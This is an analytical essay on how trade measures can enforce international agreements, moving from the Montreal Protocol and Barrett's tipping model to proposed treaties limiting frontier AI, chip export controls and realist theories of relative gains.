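The OECD thought it impossible to separate these influences. A single treaty's history is indeed not enough to separate them, but two statistical studies help a little.

*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) examines regional trade agreements, 44 of which contain a clause requiring members to control ozone-destroying chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. For each of four amendments to the Protocol, it estimates how the chance that a country which had not yet ratified would do so in a given year changed with the number of trade agreements and ozone clauses it had signed. The ranges below come from two statistical models.

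| Amendment | Increase per trade agreement | Further increase per ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

These figures are increases in the probability of ratification. If a country had a 10 per cent chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year, one more trade agreement would raise it to about 14 per cent. The ranges are wide because the estimates depend heavily on the model used, particularly for the clauses.

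Lundberg and colleagues think that governments ratified sooner to protect their gains from trade, since members could not trade the newly controlled chemicals with a country that had not ratified. That is plausible, but the study does not test Article 4 directly. It also leaves out the original Protocol, which most countries had joined before the first trade agreements with ozone clauses took effect in 1994. And some governments may have both signed more trade deals and ratified more treaties because they were opening up to the world. Even with the trade rules, developing countries took nearly eight years on average to ratify the London Amendment, and developed countries took more than four.

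Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to estimate how each government's decision affected the others. According to the summary in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019), early joiners caused others to follow because of the trade restrictions. This is better evidence for the trade rules, because countries often have less reason to act when others are already cleaning up the atmosphere, since they can benefit without doing anything.

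### The tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett modelled this effect in 1997. A trade ban hurts an outsider more as the treaty gains members, because each new member closes another market. Suppose that joining would leave each of ten equal states 2 points worse off, after counting the benefit it gets from its own restraint, and that an outsider loses 0.5 points of trade for every member.

| Other states already in | Cost of joining | Trade loss from staying out |
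|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.5 |

A state breaks even by joining when four others are members, and it does better by joining once there are five others. No state joins if all expect the treaty to fail, and every state joins if all expect it to succeed. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

Suppose that each of ten states would lose 2 points by restraining itself under the treaty, and that its restraint is worth 1 point to every other state. If all ten join, each gains 9 points from the others and loses 2, for a total of 7. Without the trade ban, a state that stayed out while the other nine joined would get 9, so each would be tempted to stay out, and if all did, they would get nothing. The ban cuts the lone outsider's score to 4.5, less than the 7 it would get by joining. If all ten join, the ban is never applied and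 no state loses any trade.

The treaty still has to reach the tipping point. A minimum participation threshold set just above that point would achieve this, or a fund could pay the first few states to join. If each state considers only how many have already joined, the first needs 2 points to join, the second 1.5, the third 1 and the fourth 0.5, so a fund of 5 points would be enough. Without the trade ban, the fund would have to pay all ten states 2 points each, or 20 in total.

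The OECD gives a similar account of the Montreal Protocol. The Multilateral Fund brought in India and China, and once they had joined, the trade restrictions made membership the better choice for almost every other country. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, were still outside, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals. The Fund and the trade restrictions each made the other more effective, so they are not really rival explanations.

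Outsiders might retaliate, however, by closing their own markets to members. Suppose each member then also loses 0.5 points for every state still outside. If five others have joined, a state would lose 4 points by joining (2 for joining and 2 from the four states still outside), but only 2.5 by staying out. The tipping point rises to 6.5, so seven others must now join before joining is the better choice. Barrett and Dannenberg show that with retaliation the tipping point is always more than half of the other states. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore find it safer to stay out.

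They tested the idea, with retaliation allowed, on students at two German universities. In groups of five, each student chose whether to contribute to a common good, and the group could vote to make the benefits of "trade" depend on contributing. When a single vote could make this link and trade was worth a lot, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 of those cooperated very well. When trade was worth less, all 20 groups tried it but fewer than half succeeded. In another version, the link needed as many votes as the tipping point (three of five, or four when trade was worth less), and those who voted for it had to contribute. Almost every group that chose the link under this rule did well, but when trade was worth less, a quarter of the groups never chose it.

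The experiment suggests that a trade threat is safer when enough countries have agreed on it beforehand than when a few impose it and hope that others will follow. However, students playing for a few euros are at best a rough guide to how governments behave.

### Tariffs on everything

A ban on trade in CFCs and refrigerators can hurt only a country that trades in them. In 2015 William Nordhaus, an American economist, proposed a broader trade penalty to address climate change. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, however much pollution was caused by making the goods. He tested tariffs of up to 10 per cent and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton in a model that divided the world into 15 regions.

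No club held together without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, tariffs of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all of the regions. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff could not sustain a large club, as Downs and colleagues would have expected. A low ceiling on frontier AI would resemble the $100 carbon price, because the states with the most advanced developers would have to give up a great deal.

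Barrett and Dannenberg criticize Nordhaus for assuming that all countries agree not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. They doubt that countries would keep such a promise, since fear of retaliation is usually what stops a country from imposing tariffs. In their own model, retaliation can turn a club that every state wants to join into one that works only past a high tipping point, or not at all. They also object that Nordhaus used an algorithm to select the final membership, which hid how hard it is for governments to coordinate. The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this trouble because its bans covered only a few goods and most of the world's large producers had already joined.

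### Is pressure to join coercion?

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. The Montreal Protocol complies with this rule because only members have duties under Article 4. India in 1990 had no obligation to cut its use of CFCs. A defender of sovereignty could reply that this is a technicality, since the members chose their own duties partly to make India's refusal expensive. Barrett and Dannenberg use the name "coercive trade agreement". They point out that outsiders may lose business as a side effect of an ordinary preferential deal, whereas members of a coercive agreement mean to hurt outsiders until they join.

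Few kinds of pressure legally cancel a state's consent to a treaty. The Vienna Convention's rule against treaties obtained by force does not mention trade. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. South Korea's membership of the Protocol was therefore valid whatever its reasons for joining, though that doesn't show that the pressure was fair.

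One reply to the charge of coercion is that no state has a right to another's market. The International Court of Justice said much the same in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It held that a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to, and that the American embargo did not break the rule against intervening in other countries' affairs. But it also found that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship in which the United States had promised Nicaragua freedom of commerce.

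The exception for promises matters because most countries belong to the WTO and have promised one another access to their markets. WTO rules generally forbid import bans and require each member to treat the others alike. Article XX of the GATT allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or related to conserving exhaustible natural resources. A government relying on it must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use the measure as disguised protection for its own industry. De Anzizu adds that restrictions on trade with non-parties should mirror those between parties, which makes it harder to call them protectionist. According to the OECD, nobody had brought a formal WTO dispute over the trade rules of any environmental treaty by 1997.

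Article 4's exemption offers another reply to sovereignty objections, since a country can escape the trade ban by changing its conduct without joining the treaty. Colombia, for example, could stay out and still trade. The exemption also helps under trade law, because it treats countries differently according to what they do to the ozone layer. The WTO's appeal judges accepted a similar approach in a dispute over shrimp fishing that ended in 2001. They had earlier faulted the United States for requiring other countries to copy its programme for protecting sea turtles, but they let it restrict imports once it accepted other programmes that were comparably effective.

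The exemption answers sovereignty objections about legal independence better than those about freedom of action. A non-party that uses it keeps its full legal independence but must observe the same limits as members. It must also send its data to a meeting in which it has no vote, and wait for the members to judge it. A government that accepted all this would probably be better off joining, if only to have a say in the rules.

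Under Hathaway's test, a stronger side coerces a weaker one if it threatens to leave it worse off than it ought to be. If no country is entitled to damage an ozone layer that everyone shares, a country that loses the profits from doing so is no worse off than it ought to be. The same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty if states had no right to build systems that endanger other countries. Governments have not agreed that states lack this right, and a non-party that believed it had the right would see a trade ban as punishment for a lawful choice.

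The measure's breadth also matters, because it affects which of the negotiators' disputed aims the measure can serve. Members can defend a ban on trade in CFCs and refrigerators as a way to keep their own limits from being undercut, even if it never persuades anyone to join. A tariff on everything an outsider sells does little except apply pressure. It is likely to bring in more of the reluctant states, but it is harder to reconcile with their right to refuse. Members could instead reward joining without threatening outsiders, by lowering tariffs for one another and leaving outsiders' terms unchanged. Barrett and Dannenberg judged in 2019 that existing tariffs were too low for such an offer to have much influence.

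Under the Montreal Protocol, a poor country that stayed out would immediately lose its supply of the controlled chemicals from members, while one that joined could keep buying them through the grace period and receive money to replace them. Few governments would consider joining on these terms an injury. But the pressure fell on countries that needed the members' markets more than the members needed theirs. The United States, whose industries used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, had supported the treaty from the start, so whether a trade ban could have brought it in was never tested.

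## Could trade measures move the United States or China?

In Barrett's tipping model, each of ten equal states loses 2 points by joining, or 0.5 points of trade per member by staying out. Suppose instead that one of the ten has a home market so large that it loses only 0.2 points per member. Even if the other nine all join, it loses 1.8 points by staying out and 2 by joining, so it stays out. With no other states left to recruit, the members would have to raise the penalty above 2/9 of a point (about 0.22) per member or pay the large state to join.

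The United States and China are the closest real examples. Exports are roughly a tenth of American output and a fifth of Chinese output. A cost of 2 points is probably also too low for them, since a ceiling on frontier AI would cost the two leaders far more than it would cost most members. If it cost one of them 6 points, even a loss of 0.5 points per member would not persuade it to join.

### Three designs

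*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing AI rules through trade. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies, according to how well their regulators applied them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods with AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. The bans would rest on national laws, so no treaty would have to give the organization special powers. Aviation already works much like this. The United States can keep out airlines from a country that falls short of international safety standards, and China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet those standards.

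Governments often leave it to others to punish rule-breakers. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with uncertified states could lose its own certificate. They admit that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade and weaken the rule. If the United States lost its certificate, for instance, every other certified state would have to ban American AI products or relax the rule, and most would surely relax it.

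Another of their models, the Financial Action Task Force, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Its evaluators found in 2016 that the United States did too little to establish who really owned American companies. That failing alone was not enough to put the country on the lists, but even if it had been listed, it is hard to imagine the world's banks shunning American customers.

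The import ban would also be hard to apply. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning goods made with CFCs because customs officers could not recognize them, and a car with AI-written software looks like any other car. And because the plan covers only civilian AI, a government could escape it by moving a project into its armed forces.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start with the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025)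 into monitored buildings.

The agreement proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team would bar outside states from buying AI chips or the machines that make them, and would ban imports of their AI services. Members could use the coalition's computers, and poorer members would get technical help. If an outside state tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, restrict its assets, refuse visas and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the facilities. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, members need not take part in measures against outsiders but must not obstruct reasonable ones, a lighter duty than Trager and colleagues propose.

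The draft lets a member withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" on twelve months' notice. But during that year the member must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it starts building superintelligence. Hathaway's defence of delegation depends on the right to leave, yet a state that left this agreement would have very little freedom of action despite regaining its legal independence.

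A third design, published online in late 2025, does not assume that either superpower will cooperate at first. Middle powers would form a coalition under an agreement that takes effect once its members account for at least 20 per cent of world economic output and 20 per cent of world population. The European Union and India together would meet both thresholds. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. The agreement would list forbidden kinds of AI research in advance, with a penalty for each. As an outsider's work became more dangerous, all members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

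### Who can cut off whom?

How much any of these threats could achieve depends on who makes AI chips and the machines and memory they require. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the chip supply chain as extremely narrow. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the best chips. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The grades below are rough judgments of how much each lever could still add.

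| Lever | Main holders | Against the United States | Against China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | None | Little, already used |
| Chip production | Taiwan | Strong | Little, already used |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands | Strong but slow | Some, partly used |
| Rare earths | China | Strong | None |
| Cloud computing | United States | None | Some, newly restricted |
| Consumer markets | European Union, India, Japan and others | Moderate | Moderate |

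In principle, a coalition that included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could stop American AI companies from getting new chips. But these governments would risk their own defence or industries. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, South Korea hosts American troops, and the Dutch company ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends a much milder measure, in which middle powers pool their public purchasing of AI. It suggests doing this inside American-led initiatives such as Pax Silica where interests converge, and alongside them where middle powers need their own capacity. It also warns that middle powers risk falling irretrievably behind.

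China's best lever is its rare earths. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China restricted exports of some of these metals in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls that October, before a deal between Presidents Trump and Xi suspended some of the controls. The United States also suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) reports that this suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. Other measures China has suspended include tariffs, port fees and sanctions on American companies, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

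The truce is the best available evidence of what trade pressure does between the United States and China. Each could hurt the other badly enough to make it suspend a trade measure for months at a time, but neither got the other to change its AI development, which would have been a far larger concession. The truce did not stop the United States from tightening its chip controls ten days after China announced the latest extension.

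China is also preparing controls on AI itself. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad. But it exempts technology that is already public and lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, so for now it poses little risk to a country that relies on those models.

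The European Union can influence foreign companies by controlling access to its market. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Google and other companies adopted its privacy rules to keep selling there. A European ban on dangerous models would be less effective, because an American company could sell Europeans an older model and keep using its newest one for research in California. Import bans affect only what crosses the border, and a frontier system could become dangerous before its developer sold anything.

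Trager and colleagues think such bans could comply with trade law. WTO rules allow a state "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether the conditions for this exception are met. Under the ordinary health and safety exception, judges would weigh how important the ban's aim was, how much the ban contributed to it and how much it restricted trade. They would also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. An international standard would help a coalition pass these tests.

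### What have chip controls done to China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers have found ways around the restrictions. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also accused Moonshot of secretly training its Kimi K3 model on an Anthropic model's outputs, a method called distillation. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports both accusations and says that Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

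The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rented chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release (BIS (2026)) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule also applies if an owner later changes what the chips are for. Data centres that already serve such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand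 now generally need a licence too, unless the customer is American.

The threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips. At half their top speed, that many chips would take about a month to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI would prohibit training, but more than eight years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore allows ordinary business and small models, but makes it very hard for a Chinese company to train the largest models on rented American chips without a licence.

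Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that China could lag by up to nine months and attributes the pressure partly to the crackdown on distillation. A year earlier, Scher and colleagues guessed that a Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. These estimates measure slightly different things, but they suggest that four years of controls have kept China some months behind and that the new rule may add a few more.

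The export controls on American chips were not designed to push China towards a treaty, and they have not done so. Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, a country could escape the trade ban by obeying the treaty's limits, but China cannot get American chips by promising to limit its AI. In the tipping model, a state's incentive to join depends on the difference between how members treat it inside the treaty and how they treat it outside. A state that cannot buy chips either way loses no access to them by refusing to join. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient, so even their certificates might not create such a difference.

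An offer to lift the controls in return for verified restraint could change this. MIRI's draft would make such an offer by giving members supervised use of chips that outsiders cannot have. The offer will be worth less to China if it learns to make comparable chips itself. The United States would also have to trust inspectors to know what China did with the chips, and some American officials would rather keep the lead than trade it away.

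### Retaliation and the prize for holding out

Critics of the middle-power design expect the United States to pressure members into leaving one at a time. If all nine ordinary states have joined and only the large state has not, a member that left would gain 2 points by no longer restraining itself but lose 4 points of trade with the other eight, so it stays. If the large state threatens that member with 3 points of harm unless it leaves, leaving becomes the better choice. The next member would then lose only 3.5 points of trade by leaving, so a threat of just over 1.5 points is enough, and the threat needed keeps shrinking with each departure.

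The proposal would have members act together and share the damage. If all nine split the 3 points equally, each loses a third of a point and nobody has a reason to leave. But even if members all impose sanctions on the same day, a superpower can still choose which country to punish. The others would have to compensate that country financially, perhaps within weeks, and the proposal's summary sets out no fund for this. The drafters concede that their first version did not deal with pressure on single members, and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties would hold the coalition together once it existed, but would also make governments more reluctant to join, especially those already worried about consent that is hard to take back.

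The drafters' other reply is that members would have to be thoroughly convinced of the danger. A government is difficult to buy off with cheaper chips or lower tariffs if it thinks superintelligence could kill its people or leave its country permanently under American or Chinese control. But the coalition would then depend less on trade measures than on dozens of governments sharing a fear that few have so far expressed so strongly.

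Trade pressure also weakens as a decisive strategic advantage comes closer. Suppose a superpower would lose 4 points a year under complete isolation, and its leaders see a 30 per cent chance of gaining an advantage worth 50 points, for an expected gain of 15. If they expect the advantage in five years, they would lose 20 points by then and do better to stop, but if they expect it in three, they would lose only 12 and do better to carry on. The drafters accept that even full isolation may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach, so they want the coalition to form early, with force in reserve.

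Military force is a poor fallback against a nuclear power. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would not call a training run an armed attack. Few leaders in Washington or Beijing would believe that Canada or Brazil would bomb their data centres. One of the drafters still thinks military deterrence by middle powers has a good chance of working. The example of North Korea, which MIRI cites as a warning to outsiders, suggests otherwise. A poor and isolated country built nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions, and nobody attacked it.

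### With both superpowers inside, one or neither

Trade measures would work best if the United States and China were both members. Scher and colleagues plausibly expect the two to attract nearly all other states. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both of them. A holdout could not easily build its own supply chain, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

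However, the coalition would only gain time, and perhaps not much. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored in one place, need about four years at half speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same sixteen chips could train an equally capable model in under two months. MIRI therefore wants to ban research into more efficient methods as well, but scientists in a country outside the coalition could continue it on a small number of chips.

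Joint trade measures would not discipline the United States or China either. Under MIRI's draft, the two countries would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Either could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the rules. The other could still rely on its own intelligence agencies and impose sanctions by itself, but that would be a return to specific reciprocity.

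If only one of them joined, the other would have the stronger bargaining position. Suppose the United States and its allies accepted a ceiling and China refused. They have already used most of their leverage over chips, and tariffs on everything else would risk China cutting off rare earths again. They would also have little time. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, a Chinese company would catch up before most sanctions had done much damage, and the members would then have to abandon the ceiling or fall behind. If China joined and the United States refused, China could threaten to withhold its metals, but it would be asking the United States to give up its lead. The 2025 truce suggests that this threat can get a regulation suspended, but it gives no reason to expect a larger concession.

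If neither the United States nor China joined, middle powers could still protect their own markets and penalize foreign AI companies that ignored their standards. They could also refine the rules and inspection methods that a larger agreement would need. But they probably could not force either superpower to stop. The hope behind the proposal is that a growing membership would eventually change the superpowers' calculations, since each could hurt the other by joining and leaving it isolated.

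The tipping model shows what this would take. Suppose eight of the ten states are middle powers and two are superpowers, and a superpower outside the treaty still loses 0.2 points for every middle power inside. It also loses 0.6 points if its rival joins, because the rival is a much bigger market. With all eight middle powers inside, a superpower loses 1.6 points by staying out, so neither will give up 2 points to join first. Once one has joined, the other loses 2.2 points by staying out and does better to join. The middle powers could pay the first superpower a little over 0.4 points to join, or each superpower could promise to join if the other did. This counts only trade and the losses from restraint, and leaves out whatever the last superpower outside might gain over its rival by being the only one still racing.

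## Why might a state refuse an agreement that would make it better off?

A superpower that raced while its rival held back would gain a lead over that rival, but the calculations so far do not include any value for the lead itself. A government that values such a lead may refuse an agreement that benefits both sides, because the other side would benefit more.

A state might refuse an agreement that would make it better off because another state would gain more. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own safety. An insecure state that is offered a chance to cooperate must therefore ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both will gain. If the gains divide two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Waltz thought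 this problem could arise even if neither state intends harm today, because each is uncertain what the other will do later. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that wealth from trade can pay for schools or for weapons, so a state may prefer no trade to a very lopsided deal.

Joseph Grieco used this idea to criticize Keohane and other scholars who thought that institutions could help states cooperate, mainly by making cheating harder. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco accepted that states fear cheating but argued that they also fear that honest partners will gain more than they do. A state with this second fear "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment", even if it would benefit from the arrangement. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of the field, describe the state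 in Keohane's theory as one that "feels no envy". Grieco's states, however, are driven more by fear than by envy. He calls them "defensive positionalists", meaning that they try above all to stop others from gaining on them.

Grieco expressed this in a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

*V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs. If *k* is 0, the state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco thought *k* was always above 0, even between allies. He expected *k* to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue is security rather than prosperity, when the state's power is declining, and when the payoffs are easy to turn into power.

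### Working with the formula

Suppose a deal would move the leading state from 2 points to 3 and the laggard from 1 to 4. The leader values its position before the deal at 2 − *k*(1 − 2), or 2 + *k*, where *k* is the weight it gives to the gap between the two states. It values its position after the deal at 3 − *k*(4 − 3), or 3 − *k*. It therefore accepts only if *k* is no more than 0.5. A leader with a *k* of 0.6 would refuse the deal, giving up a 50 per cent improvement in its own position to stop the laggard from overtaking it.

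More generally, a state accepts an agreement if *k* is at most its own gain divided by the difference between the two gains. With a *k* of 1, it accepts an agreement that gives its partner up to twice as much as it gains itself, and with a *k* of 0.1, up to eleven times as much.

Robert Lieshout, a Dutch political scientist, pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) that the formula is milder than Grieco's verbal account. He imagines a deal worth 25 units to one state and 60 to the other. By the verbal account, the first state should refuse because its partner gains 35 more. But if its *k* is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5, and the state should accept because the result is above zero.

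Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglected the status quo. A state that faces certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Measuring gains against what would happen without a deal, as the leader did above, meets this objection. The leader's choice then depends heavily on how dangerous it would be to have no deal. If both states expected 0 without one, the same deal would give the leader 3 points and the laggard 4, and the leader would accept with a *k* as high as 3.

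Even when an agreement would benefit two states equally, each can still fear that the other will cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma table, the states get 3 each if both restrain themselves and 1 each if both race. Their scores are equal in either case, so *k*, the weight a state gives to the gap between them, makes no difference. But if one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The racer then values its position at 5 + 5*k*, and the other state values its position at −5*k*.

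When each state threatens to race for ever if the other cheats, restraint lasts only if the weight *d* that a state puts on the next round is at least

(2 + 5*k*)/(4 + 5*k*).

This is 0.5 when *k* is 0 and 7/9, or about 0.78, when *k* is 1. The honest state also worries that its partner will break its promise. If the partner keeps it with probability *q*, signing is worth 3*q* − 5*k*(1 − *q*), compared with 1 if both race, so *q* must be at least (1 + 5*k*)/(3 + 5*k*) for signing to be at least as good as racing.

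| *k* | Value of racing alone | Value of being left behind | Weight on the next round needed | Confidence in partner needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0.69 | 64% |
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 0.78 | 75% |
| 2 | 15 | −10 | 0.86 | 85% |

As *k* grows, the last two columns approach 1 and 100 per cent, so a government that cared only about its position relative to its rival would never sign.

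A large *k* can also turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone racer scores only 2 and its rival scores 0, a state that ignores gaps prefers mutual restraint, which is worth 3. But a state with a *k* above 0.5 values racing alone at more than 3. A large *k* also weakens trade measures. If a lone racer scores 5, a penalty of just over 2 points deters a state with a *k* of 0, but deterring one with a *k* of 1 takes a penalty of more than 3.5.

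### Six trade codes

Grieco looked for evidence in the Tokyo Round, a set of GATT negotiations that ended in 1979. Besides cutting tariffs, governments agreed codes on other trade barriers: customs valuation, import licensing, anti-dumping duties, subsidies, technical standards and government purchasing. The customs code, for example, was meant to replace differing national methods with what the World Bank called a "uniform, fair and neutral system". *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco's book on the codes, traces how governments complied with them, settled disputes and wrote further rules from 1980 to 1987.

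By Keohane's reasoning, cooperation should have been likely here. The main players, the United States and the European Community, were allies who dealt with each other constantly, and a committee oversaw each code. Yet by Grieco's account, only the codes on customs valuation, licensing and anti-dumping worked fairly well. Those on subsidies, standards and government purchasing ran into serious trouble. Grieco attributed much of the difference to European fears that stronger rules would help American companies more than European ones.

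This is reasonable evidence that states can worry about gaps even among friends. But the Europeans signed all six codes, so the worry limited their cooperation without preventing it. Some of their reluctance also has a simpler explanation. A minister who wanted to keep telephone equipment orders at a domestic factory would have opposed opening them to foreign bidders, regardless of whether the winners were American or what their government did with the taxes.

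### One rival or many

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter a great deal between two states but much less among several. When two out of many states make a deal, each gains relative to all the states left out. A state that wants to stay ahead therefore has a reason to cooperate, even if its partner gets better terms.

Suppose a deal gives state A 1 point, state B 3 points and every other state nothing, and that A compares itself with the average of all other states.

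| Number of states | Average gain of the others | A accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | *k* is at most 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | *k* is at most 2 |
| 4 | 1 | *k* has any value |
| 5 | 0.75 | *k* has any value |

With four states, A keeps pace with the average, and with five it gets ahead. Snidal also found that relative gains hinder cooperation much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt above, for instance, they change nothing until *k* passes 0.5.

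Grieco challenged Snidal's assumptions in an exchange published in 1993, and Snidal answered with a further proof that the main result did not depend on them. The mathematics is sound, but how a state compares itself with others matters more than how many others there are. If A fears only B, it will compare itself only with B however many other states exist, and the limit on *k* stays at 0.5. The limit therefore depends on the number of serious rivals. For frontier AI, the United States and China each have one, so the other 190 or so members of the United Nations do little to make agreement easier.

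### What a lead can buy

In Robert Powell's 1991 model, states care only about how well they themselves end up. They start to worry about a partner's gains when those gains could help the partner use force against them. Their concern with relative position comes from their circumstances, so there is no need to assume that states value being ahead for its own sake.

In a hypothetical example, states A and B each have 10 points of wealth, and a deal would give A 1 more and B 3 more. Either may later attack the other, and the winner takes everything. While they are equal, each has an even chance of winning, so neither can profit from a war. After the deal, B is richer and would win 60 per cent of the time. It could expect 14.4 points from a war (0.6 × 24), less the cost of fighting, or 13 from peace.

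If fighting would use up less than 1.4 of B's points, B will attack. A can then expect at most 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 points, less than the 10 it started with, so it refuses the deal. If fighting would use up more than 1.4, B keeps the peace, so A, with the same preferences, accepts the deal and ends up with 11.

Powell's account is more useful than Grieco's for judging a particular treaty because it focuses on what a rival could do with its extra gains, which analysts can study. War between nuclear powers would harm both sides far more than any trade deal could benefit them. A nuclear-armed state therefore has little reason to fear that its rival will sell more cars, but more reason to fear a technology that might let the rival disarm it or dominate it without a war.

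Trade figures fit this account. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that trade was freer within military alliances than between them, as one would expect if governments worried about what a partner might do with its profits. But Michael Mastanduno found that American officials in the late 1980s worried about relative gains even against Japan, an ally. One of his cases was the FSX, a fighter aircraft the two countries had agreed to develop together. Critics in Washington feared that Japanese companies would use what they learned from this military project to compete with American makers of civilian aircraft.

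*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that recommends Powell's work, goes further by arguing that the contrast between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals, because dividing a good is always relative. In 1993 India and China reaffirmed the status quo along their disputed border. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, so India lost in relative terms, and the goodwill that followed did not change the division. The argument is right about territory, since two countries can't both have the same valley. It applies less well to safety from a shared catastrophe, which one state can enjoy without leaving less for the other. An AI treaty would involve both kinds of good, because it would make everyone safer and also settle who may keep a lead.

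### Can anyone measure k?

Keohane's main doubt, which others shared, was about evidence, because nobody can observe *k* directly. A realist can attribute any refusal to a high *k* and any acceptance to a low one, so the theory would fit any behaviour. Keohane also noted that a government pressing for a bigger share might care only about its absolute gains, since a hard bargainer with that aim would act in much the same way.

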